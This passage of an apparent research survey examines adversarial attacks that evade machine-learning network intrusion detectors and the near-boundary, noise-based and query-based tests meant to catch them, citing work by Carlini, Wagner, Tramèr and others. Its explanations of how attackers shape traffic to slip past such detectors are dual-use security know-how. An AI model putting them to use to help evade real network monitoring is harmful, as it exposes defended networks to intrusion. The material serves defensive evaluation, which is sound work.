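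If an attack can't improve its own objective, we learn little from it about what a better attack could do. A simple check is to remove the limit on the size of the changes. The attacker could then copy a typical benign flow's features exactly, which should get both a benign label and a low suspicion score, so if the search still failed, the problem would clearly be the search itself.

The success rates also don't show that AMDS stopped anything. They equal the error rates of the ordinary group of classifiers, 2.1% and 4.2%, which labelled 97.9% and 95.8% of the adaptive examples correctly. AMDS was slightly less accurate, at 96.1% and 94.4%, and flagged only 5.0% and 3.1% of the examples. Olukola and Rahimi caution that testing against two attacks doesn't guarantee robustness, but these two are too weak to support even a modest claim of it.

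### When the boundary is a threshold on an error score

Some intrusion detection systems learn only from benign traffic. An autoencoder trained this way reconstructs benign traffic accurately and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the system labels traffic malicious when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose error equals the threshold.

Closeness is easy to measure here because it is the gap between the error and the threshold, but it may not be very useful. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes a defense for a system whose threshold is the 95th percentile of errors on benign training traffic. Flagging everything between the 90th and 95th percentiles as suspiciously close would flag another 5% of that benign traffic.

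Bunzel and Siwakoti instead look at where the error occurs. They defend against PANDA, an attack that turns 235 packets into an image with one 235-bit row per packet. The bits represent addresses, ports, packet length and the time since the previous packet. PANDA uses a version of FGSM to change only the 32 timing bits in each row until the error score looks benign.

The first of their two detectors, called RLD, computes the share of the total error that falls in the timing columns. If the error were spread evenly, that share would be 32/235, or 13.6%. RLD flags traffic when the share is 16% or above. On traffic from internet-connected cameras, the average share was about 4% for clean traffic and 32% for altered traffic. For ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on the local network, the gap was narrower, with averages of 12% and 19%.

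Their other detector, FPC, trains a small autoencoder on the timing bits alone and flags windows that it rebuilds badly. Both did very well overall:

| Detector | Adversarial windows caught | Clean windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RLD | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 2 of 39,058 |
| FPC | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) | 1 of 1,342 |

FPC falls slightly short of the abstract's claim of at least 99% on every measure. RLD also had some failures that its total doesn't show. On a smart light bulb, it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service-detection traffic, which looks for the programs running on a device. RLD missed only 111 windows in total, so these two groups together contained at most about 150 windows and barely affected the average.

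The larger problem is that PANDA's changes mostly stop working when the traffic is saved as packets. Saving rounds the times to whole microseconds and forces them to run forwards, which returns the error almost to its original malicious level. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested RLD on the altered images before saving. The attack moves timing bits by 0.5, so those images should contain fractional values that no real packet can produce. A simple check for values other than 0 and 1 would probably catch them too. They tested FPC on saved packets, most of which could probably no longer evade the original system. So neither test shows how well the detectors would catch real packets that still evade that system.

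Both detectors also monitor exactly the feature that PANDA changes, and in the tests, the attacker doesn't know about the detectors. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could change packet lengths or other fields instead, and leave adaptive attacks to future work.

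## Attacks that go further past the boundary

An attacker who suspects a near-boundary test is running can keep changing the traffic after the label flips. This defeats any test that measures only closeness to the boundary, so the value of such a test depends on how much extra change the attacker has to make to evade it.

### The price of passing a noise test

Suppose a defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to copies of each flow and flags the flow if more than 5% of the copies change label. If the boundary is flat and the flow is at distance $d$ from it, the share that changes label is $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, which falls to 5% at $d = 1.645\sigma$. An adversarial flow that ends more than $1.645\sigma$ past the boundary therefore passes the test.

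In the earlier example, the malicious flow at (4, 2) starts 2 from the boundary, so a minimum-distance attack changes it by 2. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the flow must end 0.82 past the boundary to pass, which raises the total change by 41% to 2.82. The FGSM step that left the flow 0.8 past the boundary would narrowly fail, because 5.5% of copies flip there. A CW attack would need a $\kappa$ of about 4.1, and the classifier would then assign a 98.4% probability to the flow being benign.

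The nearest point that passes has a slightly negative $x_2$. If $x_2$ is a count or a duration, it can't go below zero, so the attacker has to lower $x_1$ further and ends at (1.96, 0). The total change is then 2.86, which is 43% more than without the test.

The number of flips also varies between runs of the test. With 100 copies, a flow exactly $1.645\sigma$ past the boundary passes only about 62% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it has to be about $1.9\sigma$ past, which makes the total change about 2.97.

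More noise raises the price:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Flagged distance on each side | Total change needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.82 | 41% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 3.64 | 82% |
| 1.25 | 2.06 | 4.06 | 103% |

But the test also flags unaltered traffic in the same band. At $\sigma = 1.25$, it flags the original malicious flow and every benign flow within 2.06 of the boundary. Lowering the cutoff from 5% to 1% has a similar effect because it widens the band from $1.645\sigma$ to $2.33\sigma$.

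This limits how much a defender can charge. A usable test has to pass most benign traffic, so much of the benign region must be free of flags, and the attacker only needs to reach the nearest part of it. (A test could also flag flows for being too far from the boundary, which would close off some of that region.)

On some datasets, such as CICIDS2017, crossing the boundary takes little change. CW never needed to change a feature there by more than 1% of its range, so an attacker willing to change features by 5% would have plenty of room to go further.

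### MANDA against a more confident attack

Wang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on NSL-KDD. They modified CW so that the classifier's confidence in the wrong label exceeds its confidence in the right one by a chosen gap. The table shows the AUC of each detector:

| Confidence gap | DB | Manifold test | MANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.952 |
| 0.2 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
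| 0.4 | 0.903 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| 0.8 | 0.895 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

As predicted, DB got worse and the manifold test held up. Adding DB to the manifold test made results worse at the two smaller gaps but better at the two larger ones, where DB was weakest. This is odd, and the paper doesn't explain it.

They had also expected DB to fail against confident examples, yet its AUC fell by less than 0.04. One likely reason is that the attack didn't push flows far past the boundary. With two classes, a gap of 0.8 means 90% confidence in the wrong label. In the example classifier, that is only 0.44 past the boundary, where 19% of copies still flip at $\sigma = 0.5$. Passing the 5% test would take a gap of about 0.97. In a steeper classifier, 90% confidence is even closer to the boundary. An accurate classifier is probably more than 90% confident about much of its clean traffic, so even the strongest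 attack in this test may have left it less confident about the attacked flows than about ordinary ones.

AUC could also hide a large drop in detection, because a detector can in principle catch nothing at a 5% false-positive rate and still have an AUC of 0.95. Wang and colleagues give only curves and AUCs for the adaptive test, so it isn't clear how many confident examples DB would catch at a usable threshold.

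The attack also did not account for the manifold test, whose score rises with the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Widening the gap therefore helps the flow evade the other test but makes the manifold test more likely to flag it. For example, if the manifold model is 90% confident in "malicious", raising the gap from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the manifold score from 0.12 to 0.40.

An attacker who knew about both tests would also try to push the manifold model towards an even split between benign and malicious. With an even split, the manifold score at a gap of 0.8 would fall from 0.40 to 0.09. This might require a much larger change to the flow, or the flow might stop working as an attack. Wang and colleagues didn't optimise an attack against both tests, so their results don't show how well MANDA would detect one.

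### What happened to detectors for images

Researchers have tested detectors much harder on images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about the detector.

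Two of the ten detectors came from Feinman and colleagues, whose combined detector is the baseline that MANDA outperformed. The first estimates how common an input's last-hidden-layer output is among training examples with the same predicted label, and flags the input if its output is uncommon. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for uncommon outputs to CW's objective. On MNIST, this raised the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images from 2.05 to 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against ordinary CW, because the altered image had a more common output than the original 80% of the time.

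Feinman and colleagues' second detector is very similar to DB, but it adds noise inside the network instead of to the input. It runs the input through the network many times, randomly switching off some units each time, and measures how much the confidences vary. The formula is the same as DB's except that it squares the lengths.

This detector still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They traced the attack's weakness to the confidences in the detector's score, which vary over several orders of magnitude and make the optimisation unstable. They then fixed the randomness in several copies of the network and looked for one change that would fool all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time.

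The table shows how much some of the detectors increased the change needed by an attacker who knew about them:

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feinman, uncommon outputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Feinman, random variation | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
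| Feinman, random variation | CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | 1.1 |

The detector based on random variation forced attackers to change images 80% more on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one of the ten detectors that they didn't completely break, but even the fivefold change was too small for people to see. This detector would have looked far stronger than it was if they had stopped after their first attack, which is a reason to be cautious about MANDA's adaptive test, since it used only one simple attack.

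An attacker could adapt the same method to DB by looking for a change that gets many noisy copies of a flow labelled benign. He, Li and Song did something close to this for images in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their attack, OptMargin, targeted a defence by Cao and Gong that classifies an input by a vote among noisy copies of it. According to the survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), OptMargin imitates the defence with a few perturbed copies and looks for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel them. The survey reports that the resulting examples got past the vote.

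OptMargin uses $\kappa = 0$, so each copy only has to cross the boundary. The altered input goes deeper because its copies must cross too. In the two-feature example, if one copy is 0.82 closer to the boundary than the flow and must still get the benign label, the flow has to end at least 0.82 past the boundary. Requiring the copies to cross controls distance directly, which $\kappa$ doesn't.

According to *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), He, Li and Song also studied the distances between inputs and decision boundaries and the classes on the other side, then trained a small neural network to detect adversarial examples from that information. This detector uses more information than a single closeness score, but an attacker could target it as well.

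None of these attacks used network traffic, where valid changes are more limited. Still, MANDA's advantage over Feinman and colleagues' detector is weak evidence of security, because Carlini and Wagner defeated that detector four years before the first MANDA paper.

### Crossing a boundary the attacker can't see

An attacker who doesn't have the target classifier can measure depth only on a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's boundary is $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$ but the real one is $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 8$. A flow that stops on the surrogate's boundary is still 0.4 short of the real one. If the real boundary is $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 12$ instead, the same flow is already 0.4 past it. So a margin on the surrogate doesn't guarantee any particular depth on the real classifier, which is what matters for a near-boundary test.

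For images, the extra change can be large. Carlini and Wagner trained two unprotected MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and used one to attack the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.1, compared with 2.05 when the attacker knew the target network. The 5.1 average is more than an attacker with full knowledge needs to evade either of Feinman and colleagues' detectors. An attacker who has to allow for an unknown boundary may get past a near-boundary test without trying to, although total change isn't the same as depth past the boundary.

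The evidence from network traffic is mixed. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples against their NSL-KDD neural network and then tested five other models on them. The table gives each model's accuracy:

| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89% | 15% | 70% | 52% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 91% | 33% | 38% | 51% |
| Naive Bayes | 87% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
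| Support vector machine | 89% | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| Decision tree | 84% | 79% | 79% | 73% |

FGSM and CW transferred about equally well overall, with average accuracy across the five models falling to 47% after FGSM and 45% after CW. If distance past the boundary were the main reason attacks transfer, FGSM should have done better, because it often overshoots. It did much better against logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours, but CW did far better against naive Bayes. This version of naive Bayes reduces each feature to a yes-or-no value, so distance past the neural network's boundary may have little effect on its predictions.

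Alatawi's larger test similarly found that FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all transferred well, which is puzzling because one would expect FGSM and PGD to end further past the boundary than DeepFool and so transfer better. By contrast, the L2 version of CW succeeded only 47% of the time on average, and HopSkipJump 53%.

DeepFool may have overshot by accident. Its distance estimate depends on how steeply the classifier's outputs change, and Alatawi's surrogate outputs confidences, which barely change when the classifier is nearly certain. In the two-feature example, DeepFool would estimate the malicious flow's distance as about 2,200 if it used confidences instead of logits. The true distance is 2. Even if the software clipped the result to valid values, the flow could end deep in the benign region.

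Another of Alatawi's results fits this explanation. A classifier trained to identify which attack produced each example was almost perfect on examples from DeepFool, FGSM and PGD, but sometimes confused those from CW, JSMA and HopSkipJump. The DeepFool examples may therefore have had large, conspicuous changes. But Alatawi didn't measure how far past the boundary any of the examples ended, so this is only a guess.

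Alatawi's own defence trains an ensemble of decision trees to label traffic as normal, attack or adversarial, without relying on closeness to the decision boundary. It cut the average success rate of transferred attacks from 56% to 3%. Seven of the eight attacks stopped working entirely, but ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, still succeeded 27% of the time.

However, the training and test examples came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate. Carlini and Wagner had tested a very similar idea by Grosse and colleagues, the extra "adversarial" class in the table above. That defense caught 98.5% of examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger. Decision trees are harder to attack with gradients, but Alatawi's results don't show what would happen if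 an attacker targeted the new ensemble.

### Moving towards the average benign flow

An attacker can also move traffic towards the middle of the benign class. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such attack, Distance to Target Center (D2TC), for networks of internet-connected devices.

The attacker first calculates the average duration, number of packets sent and number of bytes sent for benign flows. D2TC then moves a malicious flow part of the way towards those averages, keeping its values within valid limits. It changes the three features one at a time, then in pairs, then all together, and checks each result on a surrogate. If the surrogate still labels every version malicious, D2TC moves the flow further towards the averages and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

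D2TC moves a malicious flow towards the centre of the benign class, but stops as soon as the surrogate labels it benign. Suppose the average benign flow in the two-feature example is at (1, 1), which is 0.6 past the boundary, and each round moves both features by a tenth of the original distance to that point. The malicious flow changes label in the eighth round, at (1.6, 1.2), where it is only 0.08 past the boundary. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ would flip the label of 44% of its copies, so a near-boundary test could easily catch it if the surrogate's boundary matched the real one.

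A large proportion of the flows in Debicha and colleagues' experiments changed label in the first round. Some may have overshot the boundary, depending on the size of the first step, but the experiments didn't include a near-boundary test.

Debicha and colleagues split two datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, into halves for the attacker and the defender. Each side trained four kinds of model. The defender's models caught between 49% and 64% of the altered flows on average, but far fewer in some cases. XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, caught every distributed denial-of-service flow in BoT-IoT before the flows were altered and 14% afterward. For backdoor traffic in ToN-IoT, detection fell from over 90% to under 10% for every model. The attacks changed the duration of ToN-IoT flows by an average of 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the attack and the model.

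Many altered flows therefore failed to fool the real classifier, even though the attacker's data came from the same source as the defender's. A real outsider would probably have less similar data and a worse surrogate. The attacker could respond by altering the flow for a few more rounds after the surrogate's label flips. This would move the flow closer to the benign average and usually further from the boundary, which would make both DB and the manifold test less useful. It would also add more delay or padding, which may be acceptable if the original change took less than a second.

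Their proposed defence is a detector in front of the classifier. It consists of thirteen smaller detectors, each of which looks at one feature and learns from clean traffic and D2TC examples. The system gives more weight to those that caught more altered flows in an evaluation set, then combines their decisions. The better of two combination rules, Dempster-Shafer, which merges evidence from several sources, gave these average detection rates:

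| Defender's model | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 74% |

The gains are between 10 and 19 percentage points, but from a quarter to more than a third of the altered flows still get through. The detector takes about 2.3 times as long as a single classifier, which Debicha and colleagues consider acceptable for real-time use.

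The weighting is a bigger problem, because a detector's weight rises with the share of altered flows it catches and doesn't fall with false alarms. A small detector that flagged everything would get the highest weight. Debicha and colleagues say the defence preserves performance on clean traffic because it leaves the classifier unchanged. But a filter in front of the classifier can reject clean traffic, and they don't report how often it does.

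Checking one feature at a time also seems poorly suited to detecting D2TC, which makes each altered feature more typical of benign traffic. The attacker can't change how many packets or bytes the other machine sends back, so an altered flow might combine an ordinary duration and packet count with replies that don't match them. A detector would have to compare those features to find the mismatch.

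## Tests that reject inputs both too near and too far

An attacker can pass a near-boundary test by going further past the boundary, so the natural fix is to also flag inputs too far from it. In the two-feature example, the noise test with $\sigma = 0.5$ flags flows within 0.82 of the boundary. If the defender also flags flows more than 1.5 from it, the combined test catches an attacker who pushes the malicious flow to (0, 0), 2 past the boundary.

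But the attacker can still stop 0.82 past the boundary, with the same effort as before. The upper limit affects only attackers who go further than they need to, and it also flags the original malicious flow, which is 2 from the boundary. An upper limit could help more if it measured a different kind of closeness from the lower one, and if an altered input couldn't easily satisfy both.

### Two checks that should conflict

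Yu, Hu and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019). They start from two properties of unaltered photographs: random noise rarely changes the label, but an attacker who chooses the direction can change it with a very small step.

Both can be true because, as with DB, little of the noise points towards the boundary. At the usual size, an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values. The noise that Yu and colleagues used, with $\sigma = 0.1$, therefore moves it a total distance of about 39, but typically only about 0.1 towards or away from a flat boundary. This noise would almost never move a photograph across a boundary 0.5 away.

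The detector has one check for each property:

- The noise check works much like DB. It flags inputs whose confidences change a lot under Gaussian noise, which are probably too near the boundary.
- The step check counts attack steps, as A2D does, but flags inputs that need many steps, which are probably too far away. One version aims for a chosen class and another accepts any new class.

A2D flags inputs that need few steps, so the two detectors make opposite assumptions about clean images. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that most natural images in high-dimensional spaces lie close to a boundary. Wang and colleagues use high-dimensional geometry to argue the opposite.

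Yu and colleagues expected that passing one of their checks would make it harder for an attacker to pass the other. To pass the noise check, the attacker moves the image deep into the wrong class, and the step check then needs many steps to bring it back. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about 100 rounds of an attack on the noise check made the altered images about as steady under noise as clean ones. At about the same point, their step counts began to rise above those of clean images.

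They then attacked both checks at once. The attack tried to fool the classifier, keep its confidences steady under noise, and stay within a step or so of other classes. It could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for the PGD version on ImageNet, at a 20% false-positive rate:

| Attack's learning rate | Caught by noise check | Caught by step check (chosen class) | Caught by full detector |
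|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The attack failed the step check more often as it got better at passing the noise check. At the lowest learning rate, the full detector caught fewer adversarial inputs than the noise check alone, presumably because each check needs a looser threshold to keep the combined false-positive rate at 20%.

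Against attackers who knew about it, Yu and colleagues' detector caught as few as 49% of attacks on ImageNet at a 20% false-positive rate, and as few as 26% at a 10% rate. On CIFAR-10, the lowest detection rates were 37% and 19%. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector, caught less than 1% of similar attacks on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues' detector caught about 98% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate when attackers didn't know about it and changed pixels by at most 0.03.

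A detector that misses half the attacks and flags a fifth of clean inputs would be useless on a busy network. Checking a clean image also took about five seconds. But these results seemed to show that the attacker faced conflicting demands.

### Points that pass both checks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated this detector and twelve other defences. The designers of nearly all these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that Yu and colleagues' attack had failed because it combined too many aims. If so, the conflict came from the attack's objective, and images that passed both checks might still exist.

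Tramèr and colleagues looked for images that pass both checks along the straight line between a clean image and a high-confidence adversarial version of it. Just past the point where the label changes, images pass the step check but fail the noise check, and at the adversarial end the results are reversed. If images along the line start passing the noise check before they start failing the step check, the ones in between pass both.

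In the two-feature example, the line from the malicious flow at (4, 2) to (0, 0) crosses the boundary halfway, at (2, 1). Three quarters of the way along, at (1, 0.5), the flow is 1.0 past the boundary, which is between the limits of 0.82 and 1.5.

The detector makes such a gap likely. It has to pass clean images, so its thresholds must accept images whose predictions change little under noise and that are only a few steps from another class. If the boundary is flat, an altered image at the same distance on the other side also passes. If the boundary is curved, that image may not pass, but Tramèr and colleagues often found one that did, and when they didn't, they started again from another adversarial image. Under the same limit on changes that Yu and colleagues had used, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either dataset.

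This doesn't quite settle whether a better two-sided test could work. Yu and colleagues' step check used raw gradients, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when it is unsure, so the number of steps depended heavily on confidence as well as distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD steps, which don't shrink like this, but they leave open whether it would be more robust.

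### A test of how noise moves the scores

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a related test that also adds noise but looks at the direction in which the classifier's scores move. Let $L_{y,z}(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over another class $z$, measured in logits. The test computes how much of this lead is lost on average when noise $\eta$ is added:

$$g_{y,z}(x) = L_{y,z}(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\,[L_{y,z}(x+\eta)]$$

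If an attacker has altered an image of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", adding noise tends to undo part of the change and shrink the lead of "dog" over "cat". The test flags an image if the predicted class's lead over any other class $z$ shrinks by an unusually large amount. Unlike DB, it sets a separate scale and threshold for each pair of classes.

On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD examples on the best model while flagging 0.2% of clean images. Closeness to the boundary can't explain this, because Roth and colleagues found in a separate CIFAR-10 measurement that clean images were on average closer to the nearest boundary (0.27) than adversarial ones (0.37). A test that simply flagged images near the boundary would have tended to flag the clean ones.

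The test relies on the classifier being curved. With a linear classifier, the noise averages out and $g$ is zero for every input, so the test would detect nothing in the two-feature example. An intrusion detection classifier with one small hidden layer may be curved enough, but nobody seems to have checked.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that $g$ can be large for two reasons. A minimum-distance attack leaves the image so close to the boundary that noise often reverses the lead. An attack like PGD creates an abnormally large lead, and noise removes a lot of it. The test therefore catches both barely successful and overconfident attacks.

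Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the noise and crafted examples that kept the wrong label when it was added. Their detection test still caught 71.4% of these examples on the best model, at a 4.5% false-positive rate. But the attacker also tried to maximize the classifier's confidence, which increased the other part of the score.

Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for adversarial images that the model would classify with ordinary confidence. They altered each image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class, which cut the detection rate to 17%. When they also matched the logits under noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

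Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a very similar attack. It alters an image so that its logits, with and without noise, match the average for clean images in the target class. On CIFAR-10, with the false-positive rate set at 5%, the test flagged at most 2.2% of these altered images, a lower rate than for clean images.

They also trained a new detector on these examples. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker took the new detector into account. Training a detector repeatedly against updated attacks raised the final detection rate only to 2.9%.

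### Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

These failures might reflect poor detectors, and a better one might still succeed. A classifier and detector together are robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an input if they accept the clean input and label it correctly, and either reject or correctly label every altered version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with such a pair can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on the same input.

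The new classifier first runs the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the input's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches for any accepted input within $\epsilon/2$ and returns that input's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves a clean input $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct by assumption. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

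$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$$

Every accepted input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ has the correct label, so the new classifier is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the converse, using a near-boundary test as the detector. The detector takes a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ and rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. The attacker must then move more than $\epsilon/2$ to reach the boundary and more than $\epsilon/2$ beyond it.

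The two-feature example shows the same factor of two. The malicious flow starts at a distance of 2 from the boundary, so a test that flags everything within just under 2 of the boundary raises the change an attacker needs from 2 to almost 4. A wider band would flag the original flow. So if the boundary is flat, a near-boundary test can at most double the necessary change, unless it also flags the unaltered flow.

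Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier is provably robust on 39% of images at a distance of 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector reaches 37% at twice that distance, 8/255.

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. A detector's claimed robust accuracy is at least 100% minus its false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one detector, this was at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at a straight-line distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. The claims for twelve of the fourteen detectors Tramèr examined implied a classifier more robust than any known one. Most of them had been tested only against fixed attacks, so the claims were probably too high.

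The check can't show that a detector works. Roth and colleagues claimed at least 66% for their test, compared with 79% for the best known classifier. That claim raised no suspicion, yet the later attacks defeated the test completely. Yu and colleagues' claim on ImageNet was also modest, at 7% compared with 5% for the best known classifier.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection either, because it shows only that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification, which may itself be possible. The classifier it constructs could also take too long to run in practice, so a fast detector might exist even if no equally fast classifier does. Tramèr doubts that this possibility will help much, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector can still be useful against attackers who don't know about it, since the theorem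 concerns the worst possible change within $\epsilon$.

### What carries over to traffic

The attack by Tramèr and colleagues on Yu and colleagues' detector assumes that every point between two images is also an image, but points between two flows may not be valid flows. Suppose an attacker slows a 1,000-byte flow from one second to four. Its rate falls from 1,000 to 250 bytes per second, so the midpoint in feature space has a duration of 2.5 seconds and a rate of 625 bytes per second. But 1,000 bytes in 2.5 seconds is 400 bytes per second, so no real flow has these features.

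This may not protect the defender for long, because the attacker can add half the delay to the real traffic and let the extractor compute the features. The flow then follows a curve through feature space instead of a straight line, but if its features change gradually, it still passes through every distance between the boundary and the far end.

Features that change in steps are a more serious obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes had to locate a point on the line more finely than one part in ten thousand, and a feature such as packet count may not allow that precision. In the two-feature example, suppose both features must be whole numbers and the test accepts only distances between 0.82 and 1.15. The attacker can't pass, because the nearest options are (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are 0.8 and 1.2 past the boundary. But benign flows must also have whole-number features, and none of them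 would pass either.

A usable test therefore has to accept a region that contains valid flows, and the attacker has to reach that region with a flow that still carries out the attack. A flood that has to send thousands of packets may be unable to reach it, while a slow theft of files might do so easily. The difficulty depends much more on the attack and the features than on the upper limit.

Yu and colleagues recommend their detector only where clean inputs are both steady under noise and close to a boundary, and clean traffic probably doesn't meet both conditions either. They considered CIFAR-10 a poor fit, partly because its images have fewer dimensions than ImageNet's. The traffic datasets in the MANDA experiments have even fewer, with 78 or 121 features compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

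Those experiments suggest that closeness to the decision boundary varies widely. Changes of 1% were enough for CW to flip the label of every malicious flow on CICIDS2017, but on NSL-KDD, CW failed to flip about 38% of the correctly labelled records even with changes of 10%. An upper limit loose enough to accept those records might rarely stop an attacker.

Tramèr's theorem carries over more directly, as long as the measure of how much a flow has changed behaves like a distance. Many traffic studies meet this condition by limiting how far each rescaled feature can move. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, for example, uses a limit of 0.1. A detector robust at that limit would imply that a classifier robust at 0.05 exists.

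Real attackers often find it easier to change traffic in one direction than in the other, and the proof then no longer holds. Suppose an attacker can add packets but not remove them, and turns a malicious flow of 10 packets into one of 15. The detector rejects it, so Tramèr's classifier searches for an accepted flow nearby and finds one with 8 packets. The attacker couldn't have produced that flow from the original, so the detector's guarantee doesn't cover it and its label may be wrong. Robust detection might therefore be easier against such attackers than the theorem suggests.

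Tramèr's check can also be applied to MANDA. On CICIDS2017, MANDA missed 5% of CW examples and flagged 2.5% of clean traffic, while the classifier mislabeled 1.8% of clean traffic. These error rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 90.7%. If the tests used the 5% limit and the result held for every attack within it, one could build a classifier that withstands changes of up to 2.5% on about 91% of flows. CW had needed changes of only 1% to defeat the original classifier.

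A gap like that would be a strong warning sign on images, but it is harder to judge on traffic because there seems to be no agreed record of the best robust classifiers. MANDA may not need Tramèr's slow construction, though. If its manifold model could recognise altered malicious flows from every attack, the defender could use that model as the classifier.

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no two-sided test on intrusion data, and no attack that targeted both an intrusion detection classifier and a near-boundary test. The closest attack was Olukola and Rahimi's on AMDS, but it did not lower the suspicion score at all.

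Joint attacks are common in recent work on detectors in general. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses them for its final evaluation, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking every detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and passes the detector. By this measure, one of its detectors withstood the attack on 21% to 23% of inputs at a 5% false-positive rate, but on about 93% when combined with a second component. Such a large increase is a good reason to apply Tramèr's check and try a stronger attack before trusting the combination.

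## Detecting the search for the boundary from repeated queries

A near-boundary test checks each flow separately. But an attacker who sees only the system's decisions has to find the boundary by trial and error, sending many flows, called queries, and noting the decision on each. These queries may reveal the attack even if the final flow ends far enough past the boundary to pass the test.

### How the search works

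Suppose the attacker has the malicious flow at (4, 2) from the two-feature example and knows that the system accepts a flow at (1, 1). The boundary must cross the line between them. The attacker sends a flow at the midpoint, (2.5, 1.5), and the system classifies it as malicious, so the crossing must lie in the half nearer (1, 1). Each further query halves the segment that could contain the crossing. After ten queries, the attacker knows the crossing point, about (1.69, 1.23), to within 0.003.

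That point is 2.43 from the original flow, while the nearest boundary point is 2 away. To get closer, the attacker sends many slightly different copies of the crossing point. The average difference between the copies that pass and those that don't shows which way the boundary faces. The attacker uses this to find a boundary point closer to the original flow, then repeats the process there, roughly as HopSkipJump does.

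Small changes to a flow far from the boundary never alter the classifier's decision, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker's queries therefore form a dense cluster of similar flows on both sides of the boundary, and a defender who stores past flows may notice this cluster.

### Query detection on images

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries to an image classifier. Their detector uses a neural network to encode each query so that similar images get similar codes, then computes the average distance from the new query's code to the 50 nearest stored codes. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if those arrived in random order.

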